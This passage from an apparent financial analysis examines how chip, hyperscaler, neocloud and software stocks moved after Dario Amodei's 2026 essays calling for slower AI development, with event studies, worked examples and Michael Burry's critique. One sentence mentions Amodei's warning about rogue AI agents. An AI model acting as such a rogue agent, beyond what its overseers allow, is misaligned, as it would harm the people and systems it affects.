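| Tuesday 22 September | 27,244 | 7,765 | 51,864 |
| Friday 16 October | 26,140 | 7,659 | 52,002 |
| Monday 19 October | 26,431 | 7,691 | 51,966 |

### The October slide

The Nasdaq 100 set another record on Friday 2 October, after weak American employment figures led investors to expect lower interest rates, according to Schleu's *Wall-Street-Schluss* (2026). Chip stocks then fell again, this time for longer. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index dropped in eight consecutive sessions, from Wednesday 7 October to Friday 16 October, and lost about 15.7%. *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, noted that this was the index's longest run of daily losses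 since October 2008, during the global financial crisis.

The October slide was nearly three times as deep as the chip index's fall on 14 September, but it was slower, averaging about 2.1% a day. A holding worth $10,000 on the evening of 6 October was worth about $8,430 ten days later.

At first the fall hardly showed in the wider technology indexes. On the morning of Monday 12 October the Nasdaq 100 was down 0.8% at 30,634, according to *Nasdaq 100 -0,8%* (2026), a German market report. The index had therefore closed at about 30,880 the previous Friday, above the record close of 22 September, even though chip stocks had by then been falling for three days. Other large companies were again holding it up.

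The Nasdaq fell 4.5% between Monday and Friday that week, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026), and it and the S&P 500 had their worst week since late June. The AI cloud company CoreWeave lost more than a quarter of its value as investors worried about its $50 billion of debt. Reuters attributed the selloff to worry about how companies would pay for AI data centres as interest rates rose, and did not mention the September warnings.

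By the close on Friday 16 October, the Composite had lost everything it had gained since the day of the September selloff. It closed at 26,140, about 46 points below its close on 14 September. After a selloff, a rally and a second selloff, the S&P 500 was within three points of where it had been on the Friday before Amodei's essay.

Stocks rebounded on Monday 19 October, when the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index rose 1.6% and the Composite 1.11%. Michael James, a trader at Rosenblatt Securities, told Reuters that nothing had changed since Friday except that "nothing bad happened over the weekend". He thought investors had become so gloomy that a bounce was due.

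Chip stocks recovered little of their loss on Monday, when the chip index rose but remained about 14% below its level of 6 October. An index that loses 15.7% has to gain 18.6% to return to its starting level, because the gain is measured from a lower base.

The Composite was at 26,431, 0.4% above its level before the September warnings and 3% below its close on 22 September. Much of Monday's rise came from a few large companies, including Amazon, which gained 5% after Morgan Stanley named it a "top pick". On the Nasdaq exchange, 2,647 stocks fell and 2,258 rose. CoreWeave fell another 0.4%, although Goldman Sachs had just upgraded it to "buy".

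## Why did chipmakers fall while some of their biggest customers rose?

By late morning in New York on 14 September, Nvidia was down more than 3%, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, three of the biggest buyers of AI chips, were up. Together the three were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and talk of slower AI development seemed to have raised their share prices. Amazon, another of the biggest spenders, slipped.

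The split had widened by the close. The closing prices below come from 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), a Chinese account of the session, and the morning prices come from Roytburg.

| Company | Late morning | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | almost +2% | +3.06% |
| Meta | about +1.4% | +2.71% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | +1.97% |
| Amazon | about −1.6% | −1.26% |
| Nvidia | more than −3% | −3.36% |

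All 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell. 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026) cites press reports of a loss of more than $500 billion across the chip supply chain.

Part of the split predated the warnings. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Meta gained 7.12% and Nvidia lost 8.38%. These figures cover the whole week to Monday morning, although the article's summary presents them as reactions to the weekend's news. Before Monday, when the market could first react to Amodei's essay, Meta had already gained roughly 5% and Nvidia had lost about as much.

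### Luria's argument

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand while AI keeps improving exponentially. If progress slows, he predicted, "they'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have." They could go on renting out their existing capacity, and their revenue could keep rising while their capital spending fell. That would increase their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending.

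A chipmaker has no similar fallback. It sells each chip once, so when a customer stops building, the chipmaker loses future sales and earns nothing more from the chips it has already sold.

Luria compared the situation to Amazon's after the pandemic, when the company cut back on building warehouses, kept using the ones it had, and saw its cash flow surge. The comparison works for the first year or two, but AI chips don't last for decades as warehouses do, so a hyperscaler that stopped buying chips altogether would soon be renting out old ones.

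David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, made a similar point in Xinhua's *人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低* (2026). He thought that slower growth in AI capital spending might hurt company earnings, but that better free cash flow would give share prices some support.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a customer's existing business brings in $120 billion of cash a year. The customer spends $100 billion a year on data centres, including $60 billion on chips, then cuts both amounts by a fifth.

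| First year, $ billion | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's capital spending | 100 | 80 |
| Chip supplier's revenue from this customer | 60 | 48 |
| Customer's cash from operations | 120 | 120 |
| Customer's free cash flow | 20 | 40 |

The supplier loses $12 billion of revenue. At the gross margin of about 72% that Nvidia forecasts, its profit before overheads and tax falls by about $8.6 billion. Construction firms and makers of electrical and cooling equipment lose the other $8 billion of revenue.

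The customer has an extra $20 billion in the first year, but it gives up whatever the missing capacity would have earned later. Suppose that capacity would have brought in revenue of R a year for five years, starting next year, and that running costs would have taken half. At a discount rate of 9%, the cut pays as long as

0.5R × (1/1.09 + 1/1.09² + 1/1.09³ + 1/1.09⁴ + 1/1.09⁵) < $20 billion.

The sum in brackets is about 3.89, so R has to be below about $10.3 billion a year. The customer could lose up to $51 billion of revenue over the five years before building would have been the better choice.

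More cash this year doesn't necessarily make a company more valuable. If the missing capacity would have earned $12 billion a year, it was worth $23.3 billion in today's money. By saving $20 billion, the customer has then lost $3.3 billion in value. Luria's argument explains a rise in free cash flow more easily than a rise in share prices. For the shares to rise, investors must have suspected that some of the planned spending would lose money.

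The companies may not have cut the spending earlier because they were competing with each other. Suppose that $4 billion of the $12 billion is business taken from rivals. Each company then does better by building, whatever the others do. But if they all build, they take the same amount from each other, and each ends up with only $8 billion a year of extra revenue, which is worth $15.6 billion and costs $20 billion. Each would be $4.4 billion better off if they all stopped. Investors who saw AI spending this way had a reason to buy hyperscalers' shares when the heads of rival labs began to agree about slowing down.

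### What would have to slow down?

Luria's account holds only if the slowdown cuts construction budgets, and 金融界 points out that it might not. If a lab delayed a model's release from October to December for extra safety tests, it would already have used the chips to train the model, and the tests would need more computing. The delay would postpone revenue from the new model, so it would hurt companies that sell AI services more than companies that sell chips, which is the opposite of what happened on 14 September.

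A lab could also train less often without reducing its total computing. Two training runs a year on 200,000 processors take as much computing as four runs of the same length on 100,000. Chipmakers would clearly lose only if customers cut their total computing or capital spending, and nobody had yet announced such a cut. Tiarsmith argued that the shift from chip stocks to their customers would last only if hyperscalers revised their spending plans.

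Analysts disagreed about how likely that was. 金融界's *三家AI实验室呼吁放缓模型迭代* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley thought a deliberate slowdown would lower expected demand for training computing, and so the value of processors and fast memory. Bernstein, a research firm, replied that slower development doesn't have to mean less spending on computing. Luria himself doubted that the labs were slowing down at all.

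### Machine makers fell further than Nvidia

Some of the heaviest losses were among chipmakers' suppliers. Shares in Teradyne, which makes machines that test chips, fell 13.30%. Lam Research, which makes machines that etch chips, fell more than 8%, and Applied Materials fell more than 7%.

The likely reason is what economists call the accelerator effect. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 AI chips, of which 20,000 wear out each year, and wants to add 30,000, so it buys 50,000. If it wants to add only 15,000, it buys 35,000, and the chipmaker's sales fall by 30% even though the cloud company still ends up with 15% more chips. The chipmaker's factories can already produce 50,000 a year, so it doesn't need more machines, and the company that makes those machines may lose nearly all its orders for expansion.

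Suppliers of optical parts, which carry data between chips, are in a similar position because they sell more as chip clusters grow. Corning, which makes optical fibre, lost 13.74%, and Coherent lost 12.73%. Skyworks' 10.29% fall doesn't fit this explanation, because the company mainly makes radio chips for phones.

### Why neoclouds were the most exposed

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius buy chips and rent out computing, as Microsoft does, but they came under pressure with the chipmakers on 14 September. Luria put CoreWeave alongside Nvidia among the companies that a slowdown would hurt most, although his argument might seem to favour CoreWeave as a chip buyer. Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry Is Pushing Back on AI-Slowdown Calls* described CoreWeave and Nebius as "exceptionally direct tests" of the debate over AI spending.

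Debt explains a large part of the difference. If a neocloud has data centres worth $10 billion and debts of $8 billion, its shareholders' stake is worth $2 billion. If the data centres then lose 10% of their value, or $1 billion, the debts stay the same and the shareholders lose half their money. Shareholders in a company with no debt would lose 10%. A neocloud that stops building also has to pay its lenders before its shareholders receive any of the cash it saves.

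Neoclouds also depend on a few big customers, including hyperscalers. A hyperscaler that is digesting what it has, in Luria's phrase, can save money by letting its rentals from neoclouds lapse. Long contracts protect the neocloud until they run out, if the customer can pay. But a neocloud may have leased a building for longer than its customers have agreed to stay, and it would still owe rent after they left. Alphabet could cover such a loss with its advertising revenue.

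Oracle is a useful comparison because it has a large, established software business but has also borrowed heavily to build for AI. It fell as much as 6.1% in early trading on 14 September before recovering to a loss of about 4%, according to 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体、存储芯片、光通信重挫* (2026). The same report mentions a new round of layoffs at Oracle, so the warnings may not be the only cause of the fall.

*Nebius Is Still Down 21% in a Month* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Nebius's shares rebounded on 16 September but were still 21% lower than a month earlier, and that CoreWeave's had also fallen sharply over the month. Neocloud investors were therefore nervous before Amodei's warning.

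The pattern became clearer in October. On the 8th, CoreWeave fell 7%, Nebius 6% and Oracle 5%, while cloud software companies barely moved. In *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, Moadel (2026) attributes the difference to how the companies had paid for their expansion. On the 30th, surprise signals about spending from Microsoft and Alphabet sent CoreWeave down 11% and Nebius down 9% (Moadel, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*, 2026). This is close to what Luria's argument predicts, since investors sold neoclouds when they began to doubt the plans of the neoclouds' biggest customers. In the month to 6 November, CoreWeave and Nebius each lost roughly half their value (Thoelcke, *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*, 2026).

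### Would a slowdown really help the hyperscalers?

Lower capital spending can't be the only reason investors bought technology shares on 14 September, because some of the companies whose shares rose most don't build data centres on anything like Microsoft's scale. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained 13.85% and 13.1%. A fund of cybersecurity shares rose 10.66%, its largest one-day gain ever, according to 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体股全线大跌，康宁重挫13%* (2026). The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose between 4% and 7.4%.

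金融界 suggests that a slowdown eased fears that heavy AI spending would hurt software companies. That seems a better explanation for Meta than for Adobe. Investors may instead have thought that slower progress would give software companies more time before AI products replaced theirs, and that Amodei's warning about rogue AI agents would increase demand for security software. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also compete with the frontier labs, and the analyst Dan Ives expected Meta and others to use any pause to catch up. That could have lifted their shares even if investors expected no cut in their spending.

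Hyperscalers could also lose a good deal if the labs slow down. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and rent computing capacity to it. If slower progress held back Anthropic's sales, they could lose cloud revenue and their stakes could fall in value.

The illustrative customer's $20 billion saving would cover the loss of up to $10.3 billion a year in revenue from data centres it never built, because it would also avoid the cost of running them. If it lost rent on an existing data centre, it would save some electricity but still have to pay most of its other costs. If none of its costs fell, losing $5.1 billion a year for five years would wipe out the saving.

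Investors showed little sign of worrying about this on 14 September. Alphabet rose more than Microsoft or Meta despite its stake in Anthropic. Amazon also has a large stake, but its shares fell, so ties to Anthropic don't explain why the two companies' shares moved in opposite directions. Xinhua reported that Brent crude rose only about 1% that day, so higher fuel costs for deliveries seem unlikely to explain much of Amazon's fall. Luria's argument doesn't explain it either, because he had named Amazon among the companies that could profit by building less.

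## How much of the fall did the warnings cause?

Investors had other reasons to sell on the morning of 14 September. Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, was above $108 a barrel. The yield on 10-year US Treasury bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday.

### Oil, bond yields and the Federal Reserve

Oil prices had been rising since early July, when Brent cost less than $72, because fighting in the Middle East was limiting supply. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reported that an attack the week before had put an important Saudi pipeline mostly out of service for weeks.

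Expensive oil raises companies' costs and leaves their customers with less to spend. American gasoline averaged $4.32 a gallon, $1.14 more than a year earlier, so a household that bought 20 gallons a week had about $23 less each week for everything else. Expensive oil also pushes up inflation, which central banks fight with higher interest rates.

Bond yields affect share prices because government bonds are the safe alternative to shares. When bonds pay more, investors discount a company's future profits at a higher rate. The 10-year yield had risen from 3.97% before the war with Iran began in February to 4.96% on Friday 11 September. On Monday it briefly reached 5.00%, for the first time in nearly three years, and ended the day at 4.98%.

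The yield therefore rose only 0.02 percentage points over the day. Raising the discount rate from 9% to 9.02% would lower the price of the $33.33 share with 6% growth to $33.11, a loss of 0.7%. That is enough to explain the S&P 500's whole loss of 0.48%. A loss of 5.86%, like the chip index's, would require the discount rate to rise by about 0.19 points, more than nine times as much as the yield did. Faster-growing companies are more sensitive to interest rates, but even with 8% growth the share would have lost only about 2%.

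The expected Fed decision could explain even less, because share prices already reflected most of it. Traders put the chance of a rate rise at 88%, according to Xinhua. If a rise would make shares worth 2% less than no rise would, investors who thought a rise 88% likely would already have taken about 1.76% off the price, leaving 0.24% to lose when the rise became certain. Some of the news that made a rise likely, including a high inflation figure, had come out by Friday, when investors were buying shares.

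On Wednesday 16 September the Fed raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. It was the first increase since July 2023, and all 12 voting members supported it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). Fed chair Kevin Warsh said that inflation "is too high and has been for too long", but would not say whether more increases would follow.

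The Dow, which has fewer AI companies than the Nasdaq indexes, seems to have lost about 1.2% on the day of the rate rise, judging by the prices that accompanied finanzen.ch's *Volatile KI-Aktien wie NVIDIA* (2026) the next morning. That is four times its loss on 14 September, the day of the AI selloff.

Worries about interest rates and AI were partly connected, however. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that yields on 2-year to 10-year Treasuries had risen by around 0.35 percentage points since the previous meeting. Market commentators gave heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure as one possible reason, because it competes with government borrowing for lenders' money. AI companies had probably helped to raise their own borrowing costs.

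The minutes also give good reason to doubt that yields caused the fall in chip stocks. While yields rose by those 0.35 points over several weeks, share prices went up modestly, and companies that benefit directly from AI construction did better than the rest of the market. It would be odd if a rise of 0.02 points in a day had then made those companies' shares fall sharply.

### What each cause should have done to prices

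| Cause | Shares that should fall most | Shares that should hold up or rise |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive oil | Heavy fuel users and shops | Oil producers |
| Higher interest rates | Companies with large debts or distant profits | Companies with few debts and steady profits today |
| Fear of an AI slowdown | Suppliers of chips and data-centre equipment | Big buyers of chips, and companies that AI threatens |

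The prices of 14 September fit the last row best. Chipmakers fell while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Software companies also did well, with Autodesk gaining 7.8% and Intuit 5.5%, according to Choe. Investors value many software companies for profits they expect years from now, so higher interest rates should have hurt them. Choe also reports that more S&P 500 shares rose than fell, which is hard to reconcile with widespread fear about oil or interest rates.

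Eight of the index's eleven sectors still fell, which is possible because a few big losers can outweigh many small winners in a sector's figure. The spread of losses across sectors suggests that something besides AI was bothering investors. Industrial companies, for example, lost 1.44%, as one would expect when fuel and borrowing cost more. But the sector also includes makers of electrical and cooling equipment for data centres, so fear of an AI slowdown could explain part of that loss.

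### Oil prices eased, but chip stocks stayed down

Oil came close to $110 that morning but settled at $105.68, only 1% higher than on Friday. The 10-year yield slipped back below 5%. As both fell, the Nasdaq Composite cut its loss from 1.3% to 0.6%. APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) attributed the partial recovery to calmer oil prices and the losses in chip stocks to the AI safety debate.

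This is a rough natural experiment. If oil prices and bond yields had driven down chipmakers' shares, they should have recovered with the rest of the market, but the chip index ended the day almost as low as it had begun.

The fall in Asia supports the same conclusion. Shares in Seoul and Tokyo dropped hours before the 10-year yield touched 5% in the New York morning. Japan, South Korea and China all import most of their oil, so an oil shock should have hurt all three. Yet the main indexes in Hong Kong and Shanghai held up that day while the Nikkei fell. South Korea's Kospi closed 3.3% lower because of losses at Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two memory makers that dominate it.

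SoftBank's 10.7% loss at the close is weaker evidence of the warnings' effect, because its shareholders also faced a delay to OpenAI's listing. Altman's interview about the delay appeared on the same Saturday as Amodei's essay, so their effects can't be separated by timing.

### Did Nvidia's fall stand out?

Economists often use an event study to judge whether news moved a share. They first look at a period before the news, often several months, and estimate how the share usually responds to the market:

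R = α + βM + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's. β, or beta, measures how strongly the share responds to the market, α is the share's average daily drift, and e is the part of its return that the market doesn't explain. To find the abnormal return on the day of the news, the economist subtracts the return expected given the market's move from the actual return. If the abnormal return is much bigger than the usual size of e, the news probably mattered.

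In April 2026 the stock-data site base.report gave Nvidia a beta of 2.38, meaning the share tends to move 2.38% when the market moves 1%. The S&P 500 lost 0.48% on 14 September, so Nvidia should have lost about 1.14%. (The drift, α, is small enough to ignore over one day.) It actually fell 3.36%, from $218.29 to $210.96 (Kearing, 2026, *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Down 3.4%*). The abnormal return was therefore −2.22%. With 24.3 billion shares outstanding in April, that is a loss of about $118 billion in market value.

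Nvidia's typical daily swing was 2.31%, which helps show whether that move was unusual. The swing is calculated by dividing the stock's yearly volatility by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. Volatility over the year to 21 August was 36.66%, according to the price history *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* gave almost the same figure, 36.75%, for the 180 days to early April.

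That figure includes swings caused by the whole market, but the test uses only Nvidia's own. Assuming the market accounts for half of the variance in Nvidia's returns, the share's own typical swing is 2.31% × √0.5, or about 1.63%. By convention, economists call an abnormal return statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 times this swing. Chance alone would produce a move that large on about one day in twenty.

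| What Nvidia would have done without the warnings | Abnormal return | Multiple of its own typical swing |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the S&P 500 | −2.22% | 1.4 |
| Followed the S&P 500 with Nvidia taken out | −2.81% | 1.7 |
| Not moved at all | −3.36% | 2.1 |

In the first row, Nvidia's fall does not reach the threshold, because an abnormal move of that size, up or down, would occur by chance about one day in six. Nvidia makes up about 8% of the S&P 500, so its own fall lowered the index it is compared with. The second row corrects for this by comparing Nvidia with the other companies in the index, which together lost only about 0.23%. Nvidia's fall still does not reach the threshold. It does so only in the third row, which assumes that oil and interest rates did no harm at all.

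Even with a beta of 1.5, the first row's abnormal return would be only −2.64%, or 1.6 times the usual swing. Kearing also counts about 131 million Nvidia shares that were traded, 17% fewer than on an average day, which doesn't look like panic.

The warnings may still have affected Nvidia's share price. The price swings so much that the test can only detect an abnormal loss of about 3.2% or more, worth some $170 billion. Much smaller losses would still matter a great deal to shareholders.

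The fall in the chip index is more telling. If the index usually moves twice as much as the S&P 500, it should have lost 0.96% on 14 September, so its abnormal return was −4.9%. That is statistically significant if the index's typical daily swing, excluding moves explained by the market, is below 2.5%. It probably is, since 2.5% is more than Nvidia's total swing, and an index of 30 companies normally moves less than its members because some of their ups and downs cancel out. But 2026 was a rough year for chip stocks, and this was not the only fall of this size.

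Cybersecurity shares give the clearest result, since the record one-day gain of the fund that holds them stands out without any model.

On these figures, the market's general fall explains about one of the nearly six percentage points that the chip index lost. The other five probably overstate the warnings' effect, since they include the effect of any other bad news for chipmakers. Investors were already worried that chip stocks had risen too far, and some would have sold without the warnings.

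The effect on the S&P 500 was much smaller, and may have been positive. Nvidia's abnormal loss took about 0.18 points off the index, and other chipmakers' losses lowered it further, but the warnings probably helped raise the share prices of Alphabet, Meta and the software companies.

### 30 November

Amodei published his second essay on Monday 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic went public. This time he announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. If talk of a slowdown caused chip stocks to fall in September, one might have expected an actual delay to make them fall again.

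Alphabet and other AI stocks rose, and so did Anthropic. The widely repeated figure of about 8% is correct for early trading, when a Reuters report in The Straits Times had Anthropic at $98.85, but it understates the day's gain. The shares were up 11% at $102 later in the session (Reuters, *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound*, 2026) and closed up 15.86% at $106.45 (정, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 2026). That added about $190 billion to the company's value in a day.

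| | 14 September, close | 30 November, close |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% | +2.74% |
| Nvidia | −3.36% | +1.37% |
| Micron | −5.3% | +6.73% |
| Broadcom | −4.77% | +3.83% |
| Alphabet | +3.06% | +7.35% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% | +0.65% |

The neoclouds, which should suffer most from a slowdown, did even better than most chipmakers. Reuters reported that CoreWeave was up almost 9% and Nebius almost 8% before the close. Investors therefore don't always sell AI suppliers when Amodei calls for caution.

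But AI stocks were also recovering from a steep selloff in which the S&P 500 had at one point dropped more than 11% below its record, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Anthropic had gained 10.98% on Friday, before the essay appeared, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported. Over Friday and Monday, the shares rose nearly 29%, from just under their $83 offer price to $106.45. Some of Monday's buyers were probably still looking for bargains.

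Alphabet had its own good news. The investment bank Jefferies had ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best in the world, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), which also cites strong American economic figures. In South Korea, reports of extra money for a fund that supports the stock market helped lift the Kospi 6.2%, a good sign for memory makers before New York opened. Security companies rose too, but 정 links their gains to a report that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. That discovery may have helped Anthropic's shares as well.

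Oil and interest rates put less pressure on stocks than in September. Brent fell 0.9% to $90.84, and the 10-year yield stayed at 4.94%. That yield was almost as high as on 14 September, and investors again expected the Fed to raise rates within days. AI stocks still rose, so high interest rates alone evidently don't make them fall on a given day.

An event study doesn't settle what effect the second essay had, either. Given the S&P 500's gain of 0.65% and a beta of 2.38, Nvidia should have risen about 1.55%. It rose 1.37%, so its abnormal return was −0.18%. The share had also become much more volatile. New York University V-Lab's *NVIDIA Corp GARCH Volatility Analysis* (2026) forecast volatility of 56% a year in mid-November, or about 3.5% a day, so a fall of 3.36% would have been ordinary by then. Nvidia also had other problems. It had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and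 congressional committees were about to question him.

The method hardly works for Anthropic, which had traded for only six sessions before that Monday. That is far too few to show how its shares normally respond to the market or how much they usually swing.

The two announcements also gave investors different reasons to act. In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down and the heads of rival labs agreed within hours, which raised the possibility that many customers would buy fewer chips. In November, Anthropic postponed one model by at least six weeks, and investors already knew that Amodei wanted a slower pace. Anthropic's rivals had no new reason to cancel their orders, and Anthropic still had to pay for the computing it had reserved.

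## Were the warnings a cover for slowing growth?

Michael Burry answered the warnings on the night of Sunday 13 September, before American markets opened. Burry is the investor who bet against the US housing market before the crash of 2008, and whom Christian Bale played in the film *The Big Short*. In a post on X he called it "self-serving" for executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and the hyperscalers to talk of slowing down. Mark (2026), in *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger*, reproduces the post, which gives four reasons:

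1. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, "are not AI and won't be AGI", so there is nothing to slow. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.)
2. Competitors are catching up fast, and a slowdown would protect the companies already in front.
3. Companies that are about to sell shares need hype, and boasting that your product could become dangerous is hype.
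4. The talk of danger is cover for growth that really is slowing, just as the planned share sales look likely to slip.

The last two reasons don't fit the same company very well, but Burry could be right about Anthropic for one and OpenAI for the other. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and might have wanted to create excitement for the sale, while OpenAI had just postponed its sale and might have wanted an excuse.

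### Burry's bets

Burry had a financial stake in AI stocks. His firm, Scion Asset Management, bought put options on Nvidia and the data analytics company Palantir in the third quarter of 2025, according to regulatory filings cited in *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?* (Ren, 2025). O'Connell (2025) valued these bets at more than a billion dollars. Such totals usually count the value of the shares that the options cover, which is far more than the options themselves cost.

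A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose an investor pays $10 for the right to sell an Nvidia share at $200. If the share is at $170 when the option expires, the right is worth $30. If the share is above $200, the investor loses only the $10. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and must later buy it back. Short sellers also gain when the price falls, but they face unlimited losses if it keeps rising.

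Burry stopped managing other people's money in late 2025 but kept betting with his own. By August 2026 he had raised his bets against Micron and a Nasdaq 100 fund, although both bets were losing money (Moadel, 2026, *Michael Burry Ramped Up His Bets Against Micron and the QQQ ETF*). At the end of September he added to his bets against Nvidia, Palantir, Micron, Oracle and the Nasdaq 100. He wrote that he now expected to be proved right within a year, rather than in 2028 (凤凰网, 2026, *“大空头”伯里：股市应该崩盘以阻止OpenAI、Anthropic上市*). He was also swapping short positions for put options, which gave him a bigger bet for less money over a shorter period (金融界, 2026, *“大空头”伯里：为了全人类的福祉，股市应崩跌，阻止OpenAI和Anthropic上市*).

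Burry's timing was good. The October slide in chip stocks, which Reuters attributed to worry about debt and interest rates, began about a week later. He had long argued that borrowed money was paying for too many chips and data centres and that higher rates would expose this. He deserves some credit for that forecast, but it has little bearing on why Amodei and Altman said what they said in September.

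### Had growth begun to slow?

The claim about growth is the easiest to check, because a lot of information about the labs' finances has come out since Burry wrote.

| Figure | When it became public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lost tens of billions of dollars in 2025 | By mid-September |
| Anthropic expects a second quarter in a row of positive adjusted operating income | By mid-September |
| OpenAI's revenue is running at $70 billion a year | September |
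| The comparable figure, without partners' share of sales, is about $50 billion | October |
| Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue is $17 billion | After its filing of 26 October |
| OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is $10 billion, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | November |
| OpenAI's revenue has been flat for two months | December |

The first two rows come from 新浪网's *《大空头》原型Burry：“我们AI强大到危险”是炒作* (2026), which also mentioned that OpenAI's revenue growth might be slowing. In mid-September, an outsider could see that OpenAI was losing a lot of money but had little evidence that its sales were weakening.

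The $70 billion figure even suggested a boom. Axios explained in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the figure counted sales through partners in full, which is how Anthropic counts them. If a partner sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $40, the company can report either $100 or $60 of revenue. Neither method is dishonest, but comparing one lab's $100 with another's $60 is misleading.

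OpenAI was still growing very fast in the third quarter. Its revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue was also 50% higher than in the second quarter. If revenue grew steadily at 50% a quarter and totaled $10 billion for the third quarter, it would have reached an annual rate of nearly $49 billion by the end of September. That is close to the $50 billion figure, so there is no sign that growth faded before then.

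OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, closing November at about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. In *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) links the stall to a new model that disappointed customers. Landymore, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that existing customers hadn't increased their spending, and that revenue was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for. OpenAI replied that it was at a very early stage of making money from AI, and pointed to its growing advertising business and new opportunities in cybersecurity.

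A 20% shortfall means OpenAI had hoped for about $62.5 billion. Reaching that from $50 billion in two months would have required growth of 25%, equivalent to about 40% a quarter. Unless the target was an old one, OpenAI's managers apparently expected growth to continue almost as before. That makes it hard to believe that Altman was hiding a slowdown in September, although he would have seen new orders before outsiders did. Burry was right that OpenAI's growth would weaken, but he said it was already happening, which the revenue figures don't support.

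The losses support his case better. OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. That gave it an obvious reason to want competition to cost less. Landymore gives a larger operating loss, $13.5 billion. The difference may be due to costs that adjusted figures typically leave out, such as shares given to employees.

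Anthropic had much less to cover up. Its revenue of $17 billion in the quarter is a pace of $68 billion a year, up from the little over $5 billion it reported when it announced a funding round in September 2025. OpenAI's operating loss in one quarter was bigger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from bookkeeping. If OpenAI counted partners' sales in the same way, and the ratio of 70 to 50 held for the whole quarter, its $10 billion would become about $14 billion. But bookkeeping can't explain Anthropic's thirteenfold rise in a year. Burry's explanation therefore fits Amodei worst, even though he started the episode by calling for a slowdown and Altman only agreed with him.

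Burry had doubted growth since 2025, and his doubts extended beyond the two labs. Barchart reported that he published a chart in which the average yearly growth of Amazon's cloud business fell from 36% in 2018–2022 to 17% in 2023–2025, and Google's from 45% to 29%. Growth rates tend to fall as a business gets bigger. For example, 36% growth on sales of $50 billion adds $18 billion, while 17% growth on $110 billion adds $18.7 billion.

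He also accused hyperscalers of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). If a company buys $60 billion of chips and assumes they will last six years, it subtracts $10 billion a year from its profits. If they last only three years, it should subtract $20 billion a year. Colette Kress of Nvidia replied that the company's hardware is long-lasting (Fortune, 2025). The dispute matters to hyperscalers' shareholders, but it concerns AI's profitability, and a less profitable technology can be just as dangerous.

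### Was there anything to slow?

Burry bases his view that language models aren't really AI on what he calls the "parameter trap". Developers have improved models mainly by adding more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, along with more data and computing. The Miami Herald reports that Burry thinks the industry has confused producing language with reasoning. On this view, a bigger model imitates thought more convincingly but gets no closer to thinking.

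Mathematics is a good test of this, because a proof that merely sounds convincing fails when someone checks it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that anyone can verify it very quickly, but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

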